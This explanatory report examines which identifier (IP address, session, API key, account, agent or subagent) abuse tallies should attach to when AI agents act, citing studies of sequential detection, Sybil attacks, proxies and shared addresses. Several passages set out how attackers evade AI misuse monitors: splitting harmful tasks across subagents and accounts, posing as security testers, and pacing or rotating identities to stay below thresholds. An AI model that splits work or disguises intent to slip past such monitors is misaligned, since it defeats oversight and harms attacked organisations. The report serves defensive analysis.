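# Which identity should accumulate suspicion when AI agents act

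## What does it mean to hold suspicion against an identity?

Companies that offer AI models over the internet watch for misuse, and website operators watch for abusive visitors. Both often use systems that count suspicious acts and, when the count gets high enough, slow the offender down, ask for more proof of identity or cut off access. The system must assign each act to an IP address, an account, a company, a person or something else, and that choice determines who faces these restrictions. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, make the choice harder because one person can run many of them at once, and each may act under an identifier that lasts a few minutes.

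Suppose a software company's product runs on another firm's language model. The company has 200 users and one API key, a secret string that its software sends with each request to identify the company to the model provider. One user starts an agent on the company's servers and gives it a task. The agent starts eight subagents and gives each a part of the work. One subagent scans a stranger's server without permission, trying one network port after another to learn which services answer. A scan like this is a common first step in a break-in.

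The provider has to decide whether to record the event against the subagent, the agent that started it, the user, the API key or the whole company. The operator of the scanned server faces the same decision with far less information, because the server received only a burst of connection attempts from one address.

### Keeping score

An identifier is data that a system uses to recognise a party, such as an IP address, an API key or a passport number. A tally is a running score of suspicious acts against one identifier, and the threshold is the tally at which the system responds. A false alarm is an innocent act that the system counts as suspicious.

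Scans cause many false alarms. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, points out that a probe may be offensive, to find a way around a system's protections, or defensive, to verify that the system works. The user in the example may be a security tester who mistyped a client's address. A provider that bans users at their first scan will ban some testers, which is the usual reason for setting the threshold above one scan.

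An actor can stay below a threshold by spreading its activity across many identities, so that no single tally grows large. This is called a Sybil attack, a name that comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on peer-to-peer networks. These networks guard against bad machines by spreading work over several machines, but the safeguard fails if those machines are really one. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly the participants' resources match. A model provider is a central authority for its own accounts, but this helps only to the extent that it checks who opens them. It can also use linking, which means inferring from behaviour or shared details that separate identifiers belong to one actor.

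Collateral harm is the opposite trouble. It means penalties that fall on innocent people who share an identifier with a wrongdoer.

### The layers, and who can see them

The lowest conventional layer is the IP address, the number that traffic comes from. The next layers up are the session, which is one continuous stretch of use, and then the API key. The account comes next. It is a customer's registration with a service and may hold several keys. The organisation above it is the company or other body that owns the account. The highest layer is the legal person, a human or company that the law can hold responsible.

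Agents add layers that do not form a simple hierarchy with these. The model is the trained system that produces the words and decisions, and one model serves many customers. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and memory. A subagent is an agent instance that another agent started, or "spawned", to do part of its task.

| Layer | In the example | Can the model provider see it? | Can the scanned server's operator see it? |
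|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The company's server | Yes | Yes |
| Session | One user's run of work with the agent | If the software sends a session ID | No |
| API key | One key for 200 users | Yes | No |
| Account | The company's account with the provider | Yes | No |
| Organisation | The software company | Yes, as registered | Perhaps, by looking up who holds the address |
| Legal person | The company, and the human user | The company usually, the user seldom | No |
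| Model | The model that wrote the scan command | Yes | No |
| Agent instance | The agent that the user started | If the software labels it | No |
| Subagent | The one of eight that ran the scan | If the software labels it | No |

The provider sees the model's output containing the command and, with the next request, the results, but not the scan itself, because that traffic runs from the company's server to the stranger's. It knows the account for certain because the key comes with every request, but it depends on the company for anything about the user. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* asks customers to attach a string unique to each user, made by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) a username or email address. For visitors who have not logged in, customers can use a session ID. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a similar optional field, which it may use to help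 detect abuse. A newer feature, described in Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, lets a customer register each end user (a person who reaches the model through another company's product) or each company to which it resells access, and then attribute requests to that entry. The details in the entry are optional, and Anthropic relies on the customer to report them accurately.

Some software labels agents in detail. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, sends a session ID with its requests, along with the ID of any subagent making the request and, if agents are nested, the ID of the parent. On direct connections to Anthropic, it can also send a random ID for the user's prompt, which is shared by all the work done for that prompt. If the user in the example ran Claude Code this way, the eight subagents would have eight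 different agent IDs and the same prompt ID. But Claude Code generates a new ID each time it spawns a subagent, and the guide warns that the ID marks "an agent, not a person or a device".

Fewer identifiers are available on the stranger's side. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, lets a site count requests by identifiers such as IP address, cookie, request header, network number, country or a fingerprint of the visitor's software. Several of these exist only for web requests. A port scan gives the operator only an IP address and whatever can be looked up from it.

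If the subagent had visited a web page instead, the operator might still have learned little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, found that only seven published stable software names and address ranges that sites could use to verify them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Such a signature proves which product sent the request but doesn't identify the user behind it.

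Even the company in the middle may not know whom to blame. Today's logging assumes an identifiable human behind each online action, according to participants in a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025). *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A passes a task to agent B, B's tool calls an outside service, and the log records B's call but not A's involvement. The company's log could similarly record the scan under the subagent's name and omit the user.

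*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared credentials and agents that serve several users among the causes of the gap in attributing agents' actions, and says mature standards can already close it. *Auditable Agents* treats tracing who actually caused an outcome, across a chain of agents, as largely unsolved. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is mainly about a company tying each of its own agents to a named owner, which existing tools can do. That company may still be unable to reconstruct what happened once agents hand work to one another.

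### Two senses of "principal"

Writers on this subject call the party behind an identifier a principal. The term is confusing because computer security and the law use it differently.

In security, a principal is roughly anything a system can authenticate and give access to. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as the entity that receives authorisations, which makes it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". They call a principal that several people may use a protection group, and an API key with 200 users fits that description well. Shirey adds that one user may hold several principals, and that a principal can spawn several "subjects" (in practice, running processes), each belonging to only one principal. On that scheme the eight subagents are subjects, and whatever they do counts against the identity they logged in under, which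 to the provider is the company's.

The legal sense concerns whose business the agent is doing. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people consent to one of them, the agent, acting on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. DeMott and Tan (2025) also include the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations. Both definitions treat the agent and the principal as persons, so software does not fit them as worded. If we apply the idea to the example anyway, the principal seems to be the user who set the task, whom the provider may have no way of recognising.

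From here on, this report uses "principal" in a slightly looser version of its security sense, to mean the person, company, account or agent against which a provider or site operator holds suspicion. The "root principal" is the person or company at the top of a chain of agents, which is close to the legal meaning of "principal".

### Why one request is often not enough

A provider needs tallies because people can divide a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary. If it could judge each request on its own, it could refuse the harmful ones and answer the others, and would have little need to remember any of them.

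*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) begins with a real case. The attacker who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had earlier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. None of the reported questions was about how to build a bomb.

To measure the effect, they assembled fifty multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models tend to get wrong. Their simulated attacker had a weak model without safeguards and could make twelve calls per question to a strong model with safeguards. The attacker split each question into innocuous parts, sent those to the strong model, and used the weak model to assemble an answer. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, largely because it refused.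 With the best splitting method, the attacker got 50.6% right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure rose from 3% to 46%. Splitting made little difference for o3-mini (77.7% against 81.2%), which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

The exact figures should not carry much weight, because guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The finding that splitting helped most against the models that refused most is harder to dismiss. Brown and colleagues conclude that a defender has to look across a user's past requests, which requires "a stable account/identifier" to file them under. They acknowledge that attackers may respond by rotating accounts, switching to another before any tally gets large. Covert distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs without permission, poses a similar problem because a single question and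 answer reveals little.

Agents routinely divide tasks. When the agent in the example gives work to eight subagents, one might collect addresses, another write a script and a third run it, each with its own context. This can happen without anyone intending to hide anything. If suspicion were tallied separately for each subagent, each tally would cover only part of the activity.

### Too narrow and too broad

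Suppose the provider records the scan under the subagent's ID. The subagent finishes its task and never runs again. When the user restarts the agent the next day, the new subagents have new IDs and their tallies start at zero. The identifier was too narrow to keep the suspicion attached to the wrongdoer.

Suppose instead that the provider files the mark under the company's API key. The mark now stays, but the key is too broad an identifier because it also collects the marks of everyone else at the company. If the provider cuts off the key, 199 people lose the service for something they did not do. The company could lose access even if nobody did anything wrong. If each of the 200 people sets off one false alarm every twenty months, the key collects about ten a month. A threshold of five a month would be lenient for one person, but it would shut out the company almost every month.

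Providers know about both errors. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds its thresholds. For customers whose data it retains, OpenAI may revoke the entire organisation's access if the customer has not supplied per-user identifiers. If the customer has supplied them, it may instead revoke only the individual user's access, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends supplying identifiers so that one user's misuse doesn't disrupt everyone's access.

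Blocking an individual identifier is a narrower penalty, but a blocked user may be able to open a new account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers such blocks for risky biological or chemical activity, tells customers to prevent this. It also says that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, and that OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A user blocked by mistake could therefore stay blocked.

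An identifier can also be both too narrow and too broad. The company's API key covers 200 people, yet an administrator can replace it in a minute, which would reset a tally kept only against that key. The number of people who share an identifier is separate from how hard it is to replace, and moving up a layer changes both.

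## What does a running tally catch, and how does splitting activity defeat it?

A running tally is useful because ten acts that are each weak evidence of guilt can together make a strong case. Since the 1940s, statisticians have had a method for deciding when the case is strong enough. The method works only if all ten acts are counted in the same tally, so an attacker who cannot make the acts look innocent can try to spread them across several tallies.

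### Adding up weak evidence

The evidence in a single act is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a wrongdoer would do it divided by the probability that an innocent person would. If wrongdoers scan strangers' servers twice as often as innocent users do, a scan has a likelihood ratio of 2. For independent acts the ratios multiply, so three scans have a combined ratio of 8. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent and more convenient, and each scan then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the tally.

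Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the rule for when to act. The provider chooses a, the share of innocent people it is willing to accuse, and b, the share of wrongdoers it is willing to miss. It acts when the tally reaches about ln((1−b)/a). For a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the threshold is ln 900, or about 6.8. If each suspicious act adds 0.69, the tally is 6.2 after nine acts and crosses the threshold on the tenth, at 6.9.

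*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) explains where the threshold comes from. If a sequence of acts reaches a likelihood ratio of 900, a wrongdoer is at least 900 times as likely as an innocent person to produce it. Because this holds for every such sequence, a wrongdoer is at least 900 times as likely to be caught as an innocent person is to be accused. Even a provider that caught every wrongdoer would therefore accuse at most one innocent person in 900, close to the one in 1,000 it asked for.

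Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which the tester declares the suspect innocent and stops. A provider has little use for this threshold and has to keep its tallies open, because a customer who has been cleared may attack later.

The guarantee depends on counting innocent-looking acts as well. Suppose 1% of an innocent user's requests look suspicious, compared with 2% of a wrongdoer's. Each suspicious request then adds 0.69 to the tally, and each innocent-looking one subtracts about 0.01. Many simple tallies count only the suspicious requests, or flags, and never subtract, so an innocent user who stays long enough will reach ten flags.

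The observations in a tally should also be independent. When an agent retries the same failing connection ten times, the result is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Jung and colleagues guard against this by counting only a visitor's first attempt to reach each machine.

Even with a well-built tally, a provider can accuse mostly innocent people if wrongdoers are rare. If one user in 10,000 is a wrongdoer, a provider with a million users and the error rates above would catch 90 of the 100 wrongdoers and accuse about 1,000 innocent people, so about eleven of every twelve people accused would be innocent. Providers therefore have good reason to respond to a crossed threshold with a closer look or a temporary limit before considering a ban.

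The method suits port scans well because scanners guess at addresses, so most of their connection attempts fail, whereas ordinary visitors usually know the address they want. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's attempts succeed and 20% of a scanner's. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each success a ratio of 1/4. With both error rates at 1%, four failures in a row are enough to flag a visitor as a scanner.

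In a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing detector had flagged. It needed four attempts on average, while the existing detector required twenty. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless visitors, 29 of which were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on traffic for many people). The actual false-alarm rate may be higher, because the researchers used the same failure rates that the test measures to help decide which visitors were harmless.

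They kept a separate tally for each IP address and did not try to detect scans spread over several. They also considered only sweeps across many machines, so detecting the subagent in the example, which tried many ports on one server, would require a variant of the test. They found that a scanner could evade the test even from a single address by alternating between dead and live machines, because every step up would be followed by a step down and the tally would never reach the threshold.

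### When each request looks harmless

Requests to a language model seldom offer a sign as clear as a failed connection. Brown and colleagues used their covert-misuse benchmark to measure how much a tally helps in that setting. They started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept the roughly 1% on which several strong models agreed, which Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, and which weaker models usually got wrong. They then tried a range of attacks on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the results for split questions are described earlier.

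The detection test mixed fragments of these dangerous questions with fragments of biology questions that models answer freely, and a detector had to tell them apart. Its score, called AUC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 8B, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single fragments. After training on examples of the same attack, it scored 0.76.

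The researchers next had the detector keep up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious prompts, which a model read together whenever a new one arrived. With the trained Llama Guard as the reader, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Reading requests together helped, but how much depended on the model's ability to detect a pattern in them. An AUC of 0.86 still puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order, so it is too weak to justify automatic bans.

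They kept the most suspicious prompts because keeping the most recent ones had failed. An attacker could push the harmful prompts out of a fixed window by sending many harmless ones, much as the scanner could mix in live machines. This padding still raised the false-alarm rate of every classifier they tried.

All of this depends on the stable identifier mentioned earlier. Brown and colleagues respond to the problem of account rotation by arguing that each new account requires more resources from the attacker, such as a new payment method, and that the switching may itself look odd. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain.

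Later monitors do better when they can see the whole task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on transcripts of agents at work. In 582 of these transcripts, the user had divided a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on these tasks.

The monitors were much worse at telling when the harm began. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would come too late. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attack. In the typical divided task, that window is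 about ten messages long. Every monitor did poorly by that measure. A tally may also reach its threshold only after the damage is done.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that relied on divided tasks. In mid-September 2025 the company detected attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies, and attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as looking for vulnerabilities or testing stolen passwords, and assigned them to Claude subagents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The framework tracked the attack's progress, so the subagents' instructions did not need to include the attack's purpose. The attackers also told Claude that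 they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. The disguise held until "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". The volume of activity revealed what was hidden in single requests, but too late to prevent a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Brown and colleagues point out that the company does not specify how the work was distributed across identities. The gradual bans suggest that no single account did all of the work. If so, a separate tally for each account would have understated the operation.

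### Splitting the work across identities

The agent in the running example gives each of its eight subagents a fresh context. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack with the same structure, but ran the subagents under different user accounts. A weak supervising model received a hacking exercise and passed pieces of it to subagents running the stronger GPT-5.2, describing each piece as ordinary engineering work. The weak model solved 37 to 40% of the difficult exercises with the subagents, compared with none in a standard set-up without them.

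A monitor that read one context at a time caught nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation, but about 20% of attacks that split it across accounts. A monitor built for the study, which pools weak signals from many accounts, caught 65.8% of distributed attacks in a test where harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. Pooling therefore helps detect split attacks to the extent that a provider can tell which accounts belong together.

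Suppose the provider keeps a plain count of flags for each identity and acts at ten. An attacker can collect nine flags on each identity without triggering action, so 1,000 flagged acts require 112 identities. These would cost about $11 at $0.10 each, or $56,000 at $500 each. These prices are illustrative, and real ones vary widely between kinds of identifier.

| Provider acts at | Safe acts per identity | Identities for 1,000 acts | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $500 each |
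|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | 9 | 112 | $11.20 | $56,000 |
| 5 flags | 4 | 250 | $25 | $125,000 |
| 2 flags | 1 | 1,000 | $100 | $500,000 |

A provider with cheap identities cannot fix the problem by lowering the threshold. Lowering it from ten flags to two makes the attack about nine times as expensive, but with ten-cent identities the attacker would still pay only $100, and the provider would penalise many more innocent people. Raising the price of an identity from $0.10 to $500 makes the attack 5,000 times as expensive at any threshold.

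The attacker has to know roughly where the threshold lies, but can find out by sacrificing a few accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let simulated attackers learn only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Learning raised their typical success rate from 47.2% to 99.4%. In related tests that allowed retries, the best strategy found was to use a new identity for every request.

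Actual campaigns differ greatly in how thinly they spread their requests across accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) puts the largest campaign Anthropic has reported at several hundred requests per account per day, and one relay (a service that forwards other people's requests through its own accounts) at about six.

### Sharing and forgetting

Many people can also share one identifier, so their false alarms count toward the same tally. If 500 innocent users share an identifier and each sets off one false alarm every 100 days, they produce five flags a day and reach the threshold of ten in two days. At that rate, a user with their own identifier would take almost three years.

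The provider's scoring is at fault because it treats the crowd as one person. A wrongdoer may be twice as likely as an innocent person to trigger a flag, but having one wrongdoer in a group of 500 raises the likelihood of a flag only by a ratio of 501 to 500. A flag on the shared identifier should therefore add about 0.002 to the tally instead of 0.69.

A provider that knows how many people share the identifier could raise the threshold to match, but this would make a wrongdoer harder to detect. Suppose one of the 500 sets off ten flags a month. Those ten would be conspicuous on a personal account, where an innocent user would average 0.3. On the shared identifier, they are added to about 150 false alarms, a number that varies by chance by about 12 from month to month.

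Sun and colleagues found both problems in one experiment. They gave a monitor perfect information about which piece of a harmful task each request would supply, and had it record the pieces in a ledger. With a separate ledger for each visible identity, attackers who used fresh identities always succeeded. With one ledger for everybody, the monitor stopped every attack but also blocked about 22% of harmless requests for the same pieces. The researchers had deliberately chosen the harmless requests that were hardest to tell apart from the attack, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. The experiment shows that a monitor can have perfect information about every request and still fail because it groups them wrongly. Sun and colleagues conclude that protection requires either linking identities reliably or making new ones costly.

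Providers also have to decide how long a flag should count. If flags never expire, long-standing customers eventually collect enough of them to cross the threshold. One remedy is decay, in which flags lose weight as they age. With a half-life of seven days, a flag counts for half after a week and a quarter after two weeks.

Because old flags fade, an attacker can keep the tally below ten by spacing out flagged acts. An attacker who sets off a flag every 24 hours reaches ten on the twenty-ninth flag. If the gap is 26 hours, the tally levels off at about 9.8 after a few weeks, because it fades between acts by as much as each new flag adds. At that pace the attacker can commit 337 flagged acts a year. Jung and colleagues criticised earlier scan detectors for a similar weakness. Those detectors counted events within a fixed period, so scanners could escape them by slowing down.

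An attacker can use more identities to finish sooner, or use fewer and take longer. One identity on the 26-hour schedule would take almost three years to complete 1,000 flagged acts, while 112 identities on the same schedule could complete about 100 a day indefinitely. A longer half-life helps against the slow attacker, since at 30 days the safe pace drops to one flag every 4.6 days.

But a longer half-life makes the problem of sharing worse. The tally for the 500 innocent users settles at around 50 with the seven-day half-life, already five times the threshold, and at more than 200 with the 30-day half-life.

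### Suspicion as a debt

Douceur's result is about when a network can prevent one party from posing as many. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens to trust when it cannot. In its model, strangers meet repeatedly, choose each time whether to cooperate or cheat, and can return under a new name for free. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could cheat, change names and cheat again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers are treated poorly until they have built a record. Honest newcomers suffer this treatment too, and Friedman and Resnick argue that some harm of this kind is unavoidable as long as new names are easy to get. They consider two remedies, an entry fee and free identifiers that each person can obtain only once.

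Suspicion is especially easy to escape by changing identity. A seller with a thousand favourable reviews loses them by opening a new account. But the best possible tally of suspicious acts is zero, where every new identity starts, so someone with nine flags improves their standing by becoming a newcomer. This limits how harshly a provider can treat any identity, because the holder will do better to abandon it once the harm of being treated worse than a newcomer outweighs the money or effort needed to get a new one.

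A provider can discourage splitting by requiring money for each account. With a refundable deposit of $500 per account, an honest customer loses only the use of the money for a while. An attacker with 112 accounts has to find $56,000, but gets it all back if every account stays at nine flags. The deposit penalizes splitting only if the provider can later link the accounts and keep the money. A nonrefundable fee works without linking, because an honest customer pays it once and the attacker pays it 112 times, but it also shuts out honest people who cannot afford it.

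Customers also stand to lose privileges they have earned over time, such as higher usage limits. Waiting alone is a weak requirement for earning them, because an attacker can age 112 accounts in the same time as one. A record of paid, legitimate use is harder to duplicate because each account has to build its own.

If customers can earn privileges through other people's recommendations, Sybil identities can recommend one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, found that no useful method of computing reputation resists this if it relies only on the pattern of who vouches for whom and treats all participants alike. An attacker can copy the whole network using false identities, one of which will occupy the same position in the copy as the most trusted member does in the original.

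Some methods that start from a particular trusted participant resist false identities, at least in the sense that no false identity can outrank its creator. One of them treats trust as a flow through a network of pipes. If an attacker has done five units of real work for honest participants, none of the attacker's false identities can score more than five, because any credit that reaches them has to pass through the attacker first.

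Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) show in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this protection is incomplete, because it limits each score but not their sum. A hundred false identities could each score five, and if every score earns some service, the attacker receives that service a hundred times, much like the attacker with nine safe acts per identity. They propose a stricter standard, under which an attacker's total gain from all its identities must stay in proportion to the real work it has done. For a model provider, the equivalent would be ensuring that 112 new accounts together receive little more freedom than one customer with the same record of legitimate use.

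The threat of loss works best on parties who expect to keep using the service. A state-backed espionage group, by contrast, may gladly forfeit a $500 deposit for access to a government network, and a thief who uses a stolen account leaves the loss to the account's owner. In the running example, the subagent that scanned the server has nothing at stake, and the user who started it may be able to register again under another email address. The company could lose the service its product runs on, so it has a strong reason to find out which of its 200 users was responsible.

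## How well do IP addresses, sessions, API keys and accounts hold a tally?

How well an identifier holds a tally depends on how much it costs to get another, how long each one lasts, how many people share it, whether someone can steal or lend it, and what its holder loses in a ban.

An identifier's price and lifetime affect how easily a wrongdoer can escape the tally attached to it. Innocent people may also be penalized when an identifier is shared or stolen, and how often this happens depends on how common sharing and theft are.

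### Addresses that change hands

Internet providers assign IP addresses to their customers for varying lengths of time. *Beyond Counting* (2016), which drew on four months of daily activity, describes some networks that let customers keep an address for at most 24 hours and others that let them keep it for a very long time. In *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010), more than 60% of the machines kept a single address for two months.

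Both studies concern IPv4, the older addressing system, which has only 4.3 billion addresses. Its successor, IPv6, has so many that a device can pick one at random, use it briefly and discard it, as standard advice recommends. *WikIPedia* (Rye and Levin, 2025) compared the two systems using Wikipedia and its sister sites, which for two decades published the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. About 52% of the 107 million IPv4 addresses and 64% of the 19 million IPv6 addresses appeared only once.

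Some of those editors never edited again. *IPv6 Hitlists at Scale* (2023) also can't distinguish devices that changed address from devices that didn't return. It logged 7.9 billion IPv6 addresses that contacted servers that tell devices the time. More than 60% of the addresses appeared once, and only 1.2% were in use for a week or longer. The daily counts in *Temporal and Spatial Classification of Active IPv6 Addresses* (2015) are stronger evidence that devices change address. About 320 million IPv6 addresses were used to visit websites on 17 March 2015, and only about 75 million of them had also been used to do so the day before. Most of the devices behind the rest had probably been online under another address.

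When an IPv4 address changes hands, the next customer inherits its tally. If flags have a half-life of seven days, an address with ten flags still has a tally of about nine the next day, when the internet provider may have reassigned it to another household. One false alarm would then bring that household to the threshold. A random IPv6 address is unlikely to pass to anyone else, so its tally goes out of use.

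A site can count by block instead, because internet providers give each IPv6 customer a whole block of addresses. The smallest usual block, a /64, contains about 18 quintillion addresses. Rye and Levin note that some customers get larger blocks, up to a /48, which contains 65,536 /64s. If the site keeps one tally per /64, a customer with a /48 can use 65,536 identities. If it keeps one tally per /48 and the provider gives each customer a /64, up to 65,536 customers share a tally. The site usually has to guess which block size the provider assigns.

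Even so, *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020), a study at Facebook, found that single IPv6 addresses and /64 blocks were both better targets for action against malicious users than IPv4 addresses. This is probably partly because most IPv6 addresses belong to one device, so blocking one affects few bystanders. The advantage may shrink if attackers start using all the addresses available to them.

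Sites will need to count both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses for some time. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) cites Google's estimate that nearly half of users could connect over IPv6 by 2025. Many of them can also use IPv4, so one laptop may have two tallies, which the site can combine only if something else links the two addresses.

### Home connections for rent

A site operator can look up whether an IP address belongs to a data centre or a home, and has some reason to be warier of a data centre, because few ordinary visitors browse from one. Residential proxy services remove this clue by routing a customer's traffic through other people's home connections, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Often the household doesn't know this is happening. Someone may have installed an app with hidden proxy code, or bought a cheap TV box with the code already on it.

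Investigators disrupted several of these networks in 2026. Google acted against one of them, IPIDEA, in January. IPIDEA had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, with 69,000 new ones each day (The Hacker News, 2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google saw over 550 threat groups use the network within seven days that month.

In July the FBI seized hundreds of internet domains associated with NetNut, a service operated by a publicly traded Israeli company (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the network had at least two million devices. In November Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million TV boxes whose connections several proxy services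 had resold. Experts expect the action to cut the operators off from over ten million other devices (Krebs, 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*).

Another address costs a customer of such a service next to nothing. CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026), a security company's account of traffic that reached its own users, describes one scraping bot spread over 51,000 home addresses. If each address can collect nine flags before anyone responds, that bot can commit 459,000 flagged acts. Blocking neighbouring addresses helps little because the homes are scattered thinly across the address ranges of ordinary broadband companies.

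Takedowns may not reduce the supply of proxies for long. After the IPIDEA operation, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw proxy operators replace lost devices by buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. The group still expects the NetNut operation to have wider effects, because many brands were reselling that network under their own names.

When a site blocks one of these addresses, the wrongdoer moves to another, while the family with the TV box may have its own traffic flagged or blocked. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an advocacy group's estimate of how many American connections are exposed to this. In the running example, the owner of the scanned server at least saw the software company's real address. If the subagent had used a residential proxy, the owner might have blocked a household that had nothing to do with the scan.

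### Thousands of people behind one address

Many internet providers also use carrier-grade network address translation, which gives hundreds or thousands of customers the same public address. They adopted it because the registries that hand out IPv4 addresses had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. The customers did not choose it and seldom know about it.

In *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 Cloudflare study, Giotsas and Fayed looked for addresses that carriers share among many subscribers and examined how websites treat them. They collected more than 200,000 addresses that network records and tests suggested were carrier-shared, 180,000 that belonged to proxies and virtual private networks, and almost 900,000 with a single subscriber. They trained a classifier to tell these groups apart, relying more on the variety of the traffic than on its volume. A scanner may send many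 requests, but they resemble one another, whereas a thousand people use different devices and visit unrelated sites. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on addresses outside its training data, although its training labels were themselves partly inferred.

Cloudflare scores each web request for how likely it is to come from a bot. On the median shared IP address, 4.8% of requests looked automated, against 4.7% on the median unshared address. The average was 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for unshared ones, because some unshared addresses carry only bots. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as others, restricting traffic from an address once it passed a set number of requests.

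Giotsas and Fayed think the likely cause is the number of users per address. One person will seldom reach a limit of 100 requests a minute, but 500 people sharing an address will reach it if each makes one request every five minutes. The factor of three understates the harm because it is measured per address, and each limit on a shared address may affect hundreds of people.

A website that tallies suspicious activity by IP address will tend to penalise innocent Africans more often than innocent Europeans, even if its owner has never considered where visitors live. African internet providers rely heavily on shared addresses and appear to put more customers behind each one than providers elsewhere. Most of the large early allocations of IPv4 addresses went to organisations in North America and Europe, and the countries with the most users per address are largely in Africa and South Asia.

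Cloudflare's bot scores, which draw on many features of each request, did not show this bias. This suggests that the bias comes from counting by address rather than from the behaviour of the people behind the address.

### Sessions, cookies and device fingerprints

A website can get around shared addresses by recognising the browser instead of the connection. It usually does this with a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser and reads back on later requests. The site can then keep separate tallies for two people behind the same carrier address.

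But the visitor controls the cookie. Anyone can delete it or open a private window and return seconds later as a new visitor with a tally of zero. Honest visitors have no reason to do this, so the tallies that last longest are mostly theirs.

A session with an AI service can be just as disposable if the service does not require registration. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Aurora, a program that gets answers from ChatGPT through anonymous sessions. Someone whose anonymous session is banned loses nothing of value. Several people can also share one session without the provider knowing, if a program collects their requests and sends them on.

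Sessions that begin with a login are more valuable, so thieves want them. After a user logs in, the service gives the user's browser a token and accepts it in place of a password. Anyone with a copy of the token can act as the user until it expires or the service cancels it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting more than 2,100 sets of these tokens in about 34 hours. The tokens covered over 40 corporate customers.

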